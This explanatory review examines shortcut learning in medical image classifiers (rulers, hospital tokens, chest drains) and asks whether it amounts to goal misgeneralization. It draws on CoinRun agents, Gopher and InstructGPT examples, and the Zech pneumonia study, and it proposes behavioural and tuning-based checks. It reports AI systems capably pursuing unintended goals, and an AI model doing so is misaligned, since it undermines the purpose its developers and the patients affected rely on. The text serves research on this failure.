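# Wrong goal or missing ability? Shortcuts in medical imaging AI and the idea of goal misgeneralization

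## What does it mean for a medical image model to take a shortcut?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease. To train it, developers collect thousands of images, label each one "disease" or "no disease", and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its output agrees with the labels. They do not specify what the disease looks like, and sometimes the program matches the labels by using something else in the image, such as a ruler placed beside a mole or a metal token that appears only in one hospital's X-rays. A shortcut is a cue of this kind, which predicts the label in the training images but is not the medical sign that the developers wanted the program to use. A program that relies on a shortcut can score very well on patients like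 those in its training data and fail on others.

AI safety researchers have described a failure that looks similar in game-playing programs. They distinguish programs that lose their skill in unfamiliar surroundings from those that keep it but use it to pursue the wrong goal. Whether this distinction also applies to programs that read X-rays is hard to settle, and the answer depends on details of how these programs learn.

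### How a classifier learns from labelled scans

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a method that is still broadly typical. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and took the labels from radiologists' written reports. For the two larger collections, software labelled each image by searching its report for signs of pneumonia. The researchers then divided the patients in these two collections into 70% for training, 10% for tuning the settings and 20% for testing, so that no patient appeared in more than one group.

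Their program was a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through many layers of small numerical filters and outputs a probability. During training, the computer compares that probability with the label, calculates a penalty, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower it. The standard penalty, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. Because the penalty depends only on *p*, it doesn't take into account which part of the image the evidence came from.

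A chest drain can serve as a shortcut for detecting a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) built training sets in which three quarters of the images with a pneumothorax showed a drain and three quarters of those without one showed no drain. If half the images in such a set show a pneumothorax, a network that extracts nothing from the image can do no better than output 0.5 every time, for an average penalty of 0.69. A network that detects only the drain can output 0.75 when a drain is present and 0.25 otherwise, which lowers the average penalty to 0.56. A network that could identify a pneumothorax from the lung itself without error would do better still. But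 the edge of a collapsed lung is often faint, and whenever the lung's appearance leaves some uncertainty, detecting the drain helps reduce it.

Kina and Petersen conclude that there is no reason to expect a classifier to ignore a feature that is identifiable in the image and correlated with the label. They extend this to foundation models, large networks that one group trains on a broad collection of images and others reuse for their own tasks. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) add in *SHORTKIT-ML* that a shortcut in such a network can pass into many tools that developers build on it.

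### What an ordinary test can and cannot show

Developers judge a finished classifier with a few standard numbers. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, so a model that flags 90 of 100 patients with pneumonia has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, so a model that clears 80 of 100 people without pneumonia has a specificity of 80%. Both depend on the threshold, which is how high a probability must be to count as a positive result. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, explain it as the likelihood that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With an AUC of 0.80 for pneumonia, the ill patient gets the higher score in 80% of such pairs. Guessing gives an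 AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUC well below 0.5 means the model tends to score healthy patients higher than ill ones.

The imaginary drain detector from above would have a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 75% and an AUC of 0.75 without using any information from the lung. Diagnosis matters most for patients who have not yet been treated, but these patients have no drains, so the detector would give them all the same score and its AUC among them would be 0.5.

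Shortcuts are hard to detect with the usual test set because it looks just like the training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, and the network did very well on those. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

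Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right answer. People supply that expectation themselves, just as they expect a program that recognises cows to respond to the cow and not to the grass under it. The rule a network learns depends partly on its design, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) write in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* that learning algorithms "will use whatever signals are available". That is a good rule of thumb, but some signals are more available to a given network than others.

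An experiment on real scans shows how much results on the two kinds of test can differ. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) inserted a small tag into lung images that showed a mass, and varied the share of these images that received it. They then tested the networks on images with the same arrangement and on images where the tag appeared on the healthy cases instead. In chest X-rays, the more often the tag had accompanied disease in training, the higher the AUC was on the first test and the lower it was on the second. On CT slices, the AUC on the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and to 0.22 for those pretrained on medical images.

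An AUC of 0.02 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. To rank nearly every healthy patient above nearly every ill one, a network has to detect the tag very reliably. This fits what Geirhos and colleagues describe as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". The result doesn't show whether those networks could also have recognised the mass.

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A hospital causes one when it replaces its scanners, or when its emergency department uses a model trained on ward patients. Developers can check whether a shift harms performance with an external test, which uses images from a hospital or dataset that wasn't used in training. For example, they might test a model trained in New York on X-rays from Indiana. External tests were rare for a long time, and Kelly and colleagues cite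 a review of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging algorithms in which only 6% had run one. An external test exposes a shortcut only if the cue is missing at the new site or is linked to the disease differently there. A model that detects drains could do quite well at a second hospital that also X-rays its patients after treatment.

### Where the cues come from

A cue lowers the penalty only if it is linked to the disease. The link often runs through a confounder, a variable tied to both the image and the label. The hospital is a common confounder. Prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease, can differ widely between hospitals. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues gathered, the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. If each hospital's equipment also leaves a trace in its images, the trace predicts pneumonia even though it is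 unrelated to the patient's lungs. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw this as a graph in which arrows run from the confounder to the disease and to a second attribute, and from both to the image. They also found that the networks' reliance on a shortcut varied with the strength of the confounding in the training data.

The documented cues fall into roughly three kinds, according to why they predict disease. Marks of place reveal where an image was taken. They include metal tokens and the noise patterns of a particular make of scanner, which a human reader may not notice. The best-known case is the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues. It can be hard to say which mark of place a network responds to. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues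 (2026) compared X-rays from two manufacturers' machines. The images from one of them also had a letter "R" in the corner, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the letter from that of the machine.

Marks of care are traces of what clinicians have already done for the patient, such as a chest drain, surgical ink on the skin, a ruler next to a mole, or an image taken with a portable X-ray machine, which staff bring to patients too ill to move. These cues predict disease because a doctor has already suspected or found it. Pneumothorax models that respond to chest drains are the standard example.

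The third kind is the patient's own traits, chiefly age, sex and race. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) studied age in models that detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for demographic shortcuts in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology. The cue need not be visible to a person. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group on brain-scan classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, which exploited sex and race without any sign that a human reader could interpret.

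Patient traits are harder to classify as shortcuts than a metal token is, because using a trait is sometimes good medicine. Breast cancer is more common in women, for example, and a model that ignored this could perform worse. Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of a trait as a shortcut only when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

Juodelyte and colleagues sort cues differently, separating those that arise from the patient (demographic traits, anatomy) from those that arise from the environment (objects and tags in the picture, traces of the imaging process). This is convenient for planning experiments, but it groups a hospital's token with a chest drain, even though the token is evidence of where the image was taken and the drain is evidence that a doctor has made a diagnosis. Because a drain tends to mark patients whose disease has already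 been found, a model's poor result on patients without drains may have more than one explanation.

### Two ways to fail, and a third possibility

The game AI safety researchers usually cite is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play it. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour has led to reward. The agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was worth 10 points and was the only source of points. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

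Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had called for the same moves, much as shape and position had gone together for the stars and moons. To narrow down what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often.

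This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. The other outcome is a capability failure, which in CoinRun means that the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues show an example in their conference slides, where they corrupted an agent's view of the game by changing the contrast. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. The agent got stuck near the top of the map when they turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the guide with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalized repeatedly.

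When a pneumonia model relies on signs of which hospital an image came from, rather than on the lungs, and then does badly at a new hospital, it could resemble either of these agents. It may be able to recognise pneumonia but be doing something else, like the runner that passes the coin. Or it may lack the ability the job requires, like the agent with the spoiled view. We can see the runner's skill by watching it jump, but a classifier only produces a number for each image, and being very good at recognising hospitals doesn't show whether it can recognise pneumonia.

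A third possibility is that the developers specified the task badly. That was not the case in CoinRun, where the agent earned points only for the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to show that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when the intended one is correctly specified, and adds that a flawed specification and a misgeneralized goal can also occur together. The pneumonia model's task was less well specified than CoinRun's. Its developers pooled images from hospitals with very different pneumonia prevalence and penalised the network for every departure from the labels, so information about which hospital an image came from improved the predictions.

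## How can a wrong goal be told from a missing ability in a classifier?

Two papers from 2022 formally define goal misgeneralization, but they differ on a condition that matters a great deal for medical images. Langosco and colleagues require that the failing system still behave as if it were pursuing a goal. Shah and colleagues have a similar requirement, but add that the system must be able to do what its developers wanted. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin plausibly meets both definitions, because reaching a coin takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end of the level. A classifier that has learned to spot rulers may not meet Shah and colleagues' definition, because spotting a ruler has much less in common with recognising a malignant mole.

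### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues begin with a trajectory, written τ, which is the record of what a system observed and did during a run. There are two ways to explain such a record. A device follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn left at a wall". An agent does whatever best serves some goal, which may call for different moves in different places. An observer knows neither the rule nor the goal in advance, so the definition averages over many candidates:

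p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here R ranges over possible goals and d over possible rules. The term p(τ | R) is the probability that a system with goal R would produce the record τ, and η(R) is how plausible that goal seemed beforehand. If a system earns little reward in the new environment, the failure is goal misgeneralization when p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its runs, and a capability failure when the device explanation fits better.

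The researchers calculated both quantities in a small simulated maze. One program always walked to the square where the goal had been during training, even after the goal had moved. Its −log p was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where lower values mean a better fit. Starting from even odds, the probability that it was an agent was 0.9999. Another program had memorised a single route and moved at random everywhere else. Both explanations fitted it badly (72 for agent, 69 for device), and its probability of being an agent was 0.07. In this maze, the definition classified both programs as the researchers expected.

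*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) introduced the comparison, building on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than assuming it wants to reach the ground, so a stone is a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its internal numbers.

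A ruler detector looks most like the thermostat. We can describe it as trying to report rulers or as following the rule "if there is a ruler, answer malignant", and both descriptions predict the same answer to every image. In a maze, a single goal can require a left turn from one square and a right turn from another, so naming the goal replaces a long list of rules. A classifier gives one answer per image, and that answer does not affect which image comes next. Its answers therefore provide little evidence for one description over the other, and the conclusion depends mostly on how plausible the observer considered each description at the start. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call their probability subjective. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, even for the game-playing programs they had in mind.

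"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" doesn't offer its definition for classifiers, and it remarks that a wrong goal and a missing ability are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the paper suggests, capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what earns reward. A classifier's training has no such division, since everything it learns goes into one mapping from images to labels. The paper illustrates the difficulty with adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier answer wrongly. Researchers have disputed whether such errors come from a defect in the network or from its use of genuine patterns that people can't see.

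### Able to do the task, but doing another

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization applies to any learning system, including classifiers. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording a language model's instructions or training the model a little further on a small amount of data. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with a different one. If the model isn't capable of the intended task, the failure is a capability failure.

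A simple example in the paper's appendix shows how the capability condition works. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, by scoring each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice dislikes all three, and the weights that reflect her taste are −1, −5 and −3. From the few bookings it has seen, the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. These weights explain her past choices equally well, but they make it book expensive night flights. Changing the weights would fix this, so the assistant is capable of the intended task and has misgeneralized its goal. However, it is not capable of minimising the number of daytime flights, because it has no input that records them and no choice of weights can make up for that.

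The same question arises for a skin classifier that responds to rulers. It might also compute something informative about the mole, which a small adjustment could make it use, or it might not. We can't tell which by looking at the network's millions of unlabeled weights. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and they describe what quick tuning can achieve as "a thorny question" even for the flight assistant.

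### The ruler and the hospital as listed examples

In another appendix, Shah and colleagues write that spurious correlations in image classification, which is to say shortcuts, "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". They list four cases from earlier research:

| Images | What the developers wanted the model to find | What it found instead |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Tumours | Rulers |
| Chest X-rays | Pneumonia | The hospital of origin |
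| Photographs of faces | Criminality | Smiling |
| Wolves and huskies | Wolves | Snow on the ground |

The skin case comes from Narla and colleagues, who noted that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the image contained a ruler. The accompanying text also cites a study by Winkler and colleagues that found a similar problem with another cue. Shah and colleagues call that cue patches, though the title of Winkler's paper refers to surgical skin markings. The pneumonia case comes from Zech and colleagues, whose model Shah and colleagues describe as more likely to predict pneumonia for hospitals with sicker patients. The face classifier comes from a study that Shah and colleagues explicitly decline to endorse.

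Shah and colleagues also name the capability that each model kept, but they list only "image feature detection" for all four. Their own definition is much more demanding, since it requires a model to be capable of the intended task. Any network that has learned to find rulers can detect image features, even if it judges moles very badly, so this entry doesn't help distinguish a wrong goal from a missing ability.

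The paper's main examples have better evidence on this point. In one, the researchers gave the language model Gopher sums with unknown quantities, and it was supposed to ask for the missing values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, with nothing missing, it asked what 6 was and then correctly answered 8. The model could do the arithmetic that the intended task needed, but it also pursued the pointless aim of asking at least one question. The appendix has no such evidence for its ruler and hospital examples, but Shah and colleagues present these cases as interpretations ("one can interpret this as…"), not as tested results.

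In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, by contrast, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) say that shortcut learning and overfitting can be viewed as failures of capability, and distinguish them from cases where models act capably against their developers' intent. They mention this only in passing and don't test it on image models.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, uses the ruler case to argue that the categories overlap. She points out that a system that has learned to call lesions with rulers malignant will fail to predict actual malignancy on more varied images, so the wrong goal comes with a capability failure. This is convincing if "capability" means how well the system performs as it stands, which is what a clinic cares about. In the sense that Shah and colleagues use, however, poor performance before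 tuning doesn't settle whether the capability is missing, since the flight assistant also performs terribly until someone changes its weights.

### Three checks on a classifier

A researcher can turn Shah and colleagues' definition into three checks. The first is whether the classifier fails at the intended task when the shortcut is no longer linked to the disease. The second is whether its errors follow the shortcut. The third is whether it quickly learns the intended task when lightly tuned on images where the shortcut is useless.

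An invented example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose a marker appeared in the images of nearly all the diseased patients in a training set and almost none of the healthy ones. A researcher then assembles 400 test images, 100 for each combination of diseased or healthy, with or without the marker. The table gives the number of correct answers expected from four classifiers.

| Group of 100 images | Perfect marker detector | Guesser | Always answers "diseased" | Mixed classifier |
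|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, marker | 100 | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Diseased, no marker | 0 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Healthy, marker | 0 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Healthy, no marker | 100 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The marker detector, the guesser and the classifier that always answers "diseased" all have an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.5. A developer who saw only these overall figures would conclude that each classifier's performance had fallen to chance, and might reasonably attribute this to a lack of ability.

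The marker detector is right whenever marker and disease agree and wrong whenever they conflict, whereas the guesser is right about half the time in each group. Chance can't plausibly explain the marker detector's results. In a group of 100, a guesser would usually get between 40 and 60 right. The standard deviation is 5, so a score of 0 or 100 is ten standard deviations from the expected 50. If we grade the marker detector on the question "is there a marker?", it gets all 400 right, which meets the requirement that behaviour be consistent with another goal. The guesser doesn't meet this requirement for any obvious task, and is the classifier's equivalent of an agent that gets stuck.

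Actual classifiers are more likely to resemble the mixed classifier in the last column, which does neither task especially well. It is right about the disease in 300 of 400 images, and its answers match the presence of the marker in 260. Shah and colleagues looked for models that come close to the best possible score on some other task, and 65% is far below that. But they also allow for partial cases. In one of their games, an agent had to gather apples and also shields against monsters. After the monsters were gone, it still gathered too many shields, but fewer than it could have, so they placed it in the middle of a spectrum from the intended goal to the fully misgeneralized one. Similarly, one could measure how much the mixed classifier relies on the marker by the 30-point difference between its scores when marker and disease agree (90) and when they conflict (60). The guesser's difference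 is 0 and the marker detector's is 100.

A system's errors can suggest that it is following an irrelevant cue, even when it fails so seldom that its overall success rate barely reveals the problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes, some of which contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with a useless key, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time.

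### What light tuning adds

The pattern of errors doesn't show what else a network can do. Suppose two networks, A and B, both behave as perfect marker detectors, with scores of 100, 0, 0 and 100. A also computes features of the diseased tissue, though these have almost no effect on its output, while B computes nothing useful about the tissue. A test that only counts their answers on the 400 images can't distinguish them.

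The researcher now tunes A and B on 40 new images, ten from each group, so that the marker no longer helps. Suppose that A's score rises to 85 in every group, while B's falls to around 50. A third network, which starts from random numbers and trains on the same 40 images, also scores around 50. A scores much higher than this new network after training on the same images, so it was already capable of the intended task but was doing a different one. B does no better than the new network. B might also reach 85 with 4,000 images, but if the new network needs 4,000 too, then B learned the task during tuning and did not have the ability before. Although both would have made the same mistakes in a hospital before tuning, A misgeneralized its goal and B is a capability failure, in the terms of Shah and colleagues.

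The comparison with a newcomer is essential, and it may need to be stricter than their wording suggests. Many medical networks are pretrained on ordinary photographs, which teaches them to detect edges and textures. Such a network may learn to recognise pneumonia from fewer X-rays than one that starts from random numbers, so it would count as somewhat capable of the task before it had been trained on any X-rays. A fairer comparison is with the same pretrained network before it was trained on the disease. If the marker detector learns to recognise pneumonia no faster than that network, its training on the disease labels has given it no medical ability that we can detect.

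A negative result is less informative than a positive one, because when light tuning fails, the network may lack the ability or may hold the relevant information in a form that the tuning can't reach. How many images and how much adjustment count as "light" is also a matter of judgement. For medical images, researchers often use last-layer retraining, which keeps the network's features fixed and refits only the final decision. This makes it harder for the network to learn new features during the test.

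Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which they knew from the start that the ability was present. They trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions tagged A correctly and refused those tagged B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both tags. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions dropped from 40% to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice. It still had the ability to answer the B questions, since it could answer the same questions when they were tagged A.

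In a variant of the experiment, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. A model has to work out the correct answer to do that consistently, so its wrong answers are evidence that it can answer correctly. The marker detector's scores of zero aren't evidence that it can detect the disease, because it can get every conflicting image wrong by looking at the marker alone.

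Both 2022 definitions apply only if training rewarded the right thing, but none of the checks covers the training labels. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, a language model that gave advice on shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be harmless, only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first. If the raters preferred such answers, the model was doing what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the specification.

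### Can a classifier have a goal at all?

Some researchers would object to the word "goal" even for network A. Hadshar argues that existing examples show only behavioural goal misgeneralization, because nobody can yet look inside a system and confirm which goal it has learned, if any. In an interview for Hadshar's review, Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote Shah's paper, described the term as partly a shorthand and said of a system in such examples, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

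*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a more demanding kind of goal. A system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. An image classifier passes the image through its layers once and outputs a probability. It can do this without predicting what will happen to the patient or preferring one result over another, so a ruler detector almost certainly has no goal in this sense. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but with the emphasis on shortcuts in what a system is trying to achieve rather than in how it responds. Answering "malignant" when an image contains a ruler looks like a shortcut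 in how the system responds.

Shah and colleagues reply that their definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. The model's behaviour only has to amount to doing some other task well. Hadshar similarly argues that if a capable system acts as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal workings.

This reply is sound, but if a "goal" is just a task that the model does well, then calling the marker a wrong goal adds nothing to the observation that the classifier detects markers. Telling the two failures apart in a classifier therefore depends mostly on the capability condition.

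It is also hard to say which other task the model is doing. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A skin classifier could likewise be detecting rulers, straight edges with tick marks, or any object next to a mole. If every object next to a mole in the test images is a ruler, all three possibilities give the same results. Researchers can rule some out by testing more images, for example of moles next to coins or strips of tape, but they can never narrow the possibilities to a single description.

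Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. As part of their case, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is good evidence that a network's goal need not be recognisable from its weights, but it is less of a problem for the checks above, which rely on what a network does with chosen images. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if their users state the assumptions behind them.

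*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers a way to test whether behaviour is coherent enough to be described as pursuing a goal. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then placed them in mazes with pairs of objects. Most of these pairs were ones the agents had never had to choose between. For each agent, they used some of its choices to give every object a single score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A similar test for a classifier would estimate its reliance on a marker from one set of images and use that estimate to predict its errors on another. Accurate predictions would show that the errors were systematic, but not whether the classifier was able to do better.

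### A definition without the capability condition

A newer definition would change the verdict on network B. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) say that a system misgeneralizes its goal if it performs optimally at the intended task in training, then performs optimally at some other task on new data while doing very badly at the intended one. The definition doesn't require that the system be able to do the intended task on the new data. If the marker had appeared in every training image that showed the disease and in no others, B would have scored perfectly in training and gone on to detect the marker perfectly in new images. It would then count as goal misgeneralization even though it had learned nothing about the disease.

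But clinical shortcuts are rarely that reliable. If the marker matches the disease in only 95% of training images, a classifier that also used the tissue could outperform one that used only the marker. B's training performance would then not be optimal, so B would fall outside Friedl and colleagues' definition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this by considering training that only gets close to the best possible score. In their mazes, a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the corner, and only the rare mazes with cheese elsewhere distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". They prove that if the share of such mazes is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short, training can produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. By analogy, if marker and disease conflict in 2% of training images and training may stop within 3 percentage points of the best score,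 it could produce a pure marker detector. The proof shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that when two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, a training method that accepts any optimally performing system may produce one with the wrong goal. Even an optimal training score therefore doesn't guarantee the right goal, but researchers can still try to separate the goals later by testing the model on images where they conflict. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure on these images can reflect limited capability instead of a different goal, and they recommend examining a model's internal representations alongside its behaviour.

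The two failures may also have a common cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the distinction as a sensible description of behaviour, but discusses agents in which one defect contributes to both failures. These agents set their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. A faulty estimate is partly a failure of capability, and it also leads the agent to pursue targets it should have rejected. A classifier could fail in a similar way, because a marker like the chest drain helps most when the network detects the disease itself poorly. The missing ability would then partly explain the wrong goal.

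## Did the pneumonia model learn a wrong goal, or did training reward knowing the hospital?

Shah and colleagues list the pneumonia model as one that detects hospitals, although its developers wanted it to detect pneumonia. The original study supports only part of that description. The model used information about the hospital, but within a single hospital it ranked patients about as well as a model trained only there. Using that information also made its predictions more accurate on the pooled training images, so the problem came partly from the training objective.

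### Three networks and four test sets

Zech and colleagues used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. The prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Part of the difference comes from the patients, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana images showed outpatients.

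The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each network's AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

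Zech and colleagues drew attention to the bottom row, where the AUC falls from 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals to 0.815 at Indiana. The pooled network's results within each hospital matter just as much, and they are close to those of the network trained at that hospital alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH). At Indiana the pooled network had the highest AUC of the three, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.745 to 0.885.

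The pooled network had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but a much lower one on each hospital's images alone. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia patient and one pneumonia-free patient, that a model ranks correctly. In the pooled test set, about three quarters of these pairs match a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free image from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by telling the two hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ignoring the images and ranking patients only by the pneumonia prevalence at their hospital. The published figures imply that the pooled network ranked at least 97% of these cross-hospital pairs correctly, compared with 73% to 81% of the pairs from within one hospital.

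Recognising the hospital may not explain all of that. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not learn differences between hospitals, yet it still reached 0.862 on the pooled test. Perhaps very ill inpatients look sicker on an X-ray than most NIH patients.

### How easily a network can name the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, however. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, they found that an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95%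 certainty.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on only the central 8 × 8 pixels of chest X-rays from four public collections. With the collections grouped into two pairs, a network identified which pair an image came from 99.6% of the time.

These results show that information about the hospital is available, but not that a pneumonia model uses it. Different networks identified the hospital and detected pneumonia. Compton and colleagues also found that networks trained to detect disease at a single hospital carry enough information to tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training. Knowing the hospital could not have helped these networks in training, because all their training images came from the same one.

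The same difficulty exists within Mount Sinai. A network told portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients (41.1% against 32.8%).

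Kelly and colleagues write that the pneumonia algorithm learned an association between portable machines and pneumonia, but Zech and colleagues said only that a network could do this. If the two departmental percentages apply to images as well as patients, the paper's counts imply a prevalence of about 17% among Mount Sinai's remaining images. A network that detected only whether a scan was portable could then reach an AUC of about 0.60 within the hospital. That is well below the pneumonia network's AUC of 0.805 there, but some of that network's apparent skill at reading lungs may come from detecting portable scans.

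### Why pooled training favours the shortcut

The advantage of knowing the hospital follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Let *x* be the appearance of the lungs, *h* the hospital and *D* pneumonia. If pneumonia looks the same at every hospital, then

log [P(D | x, h) / P(no D | x, h)] = log [p(x | D) / p(x | no D)] + log [P(D | h) / P(no D | h)]

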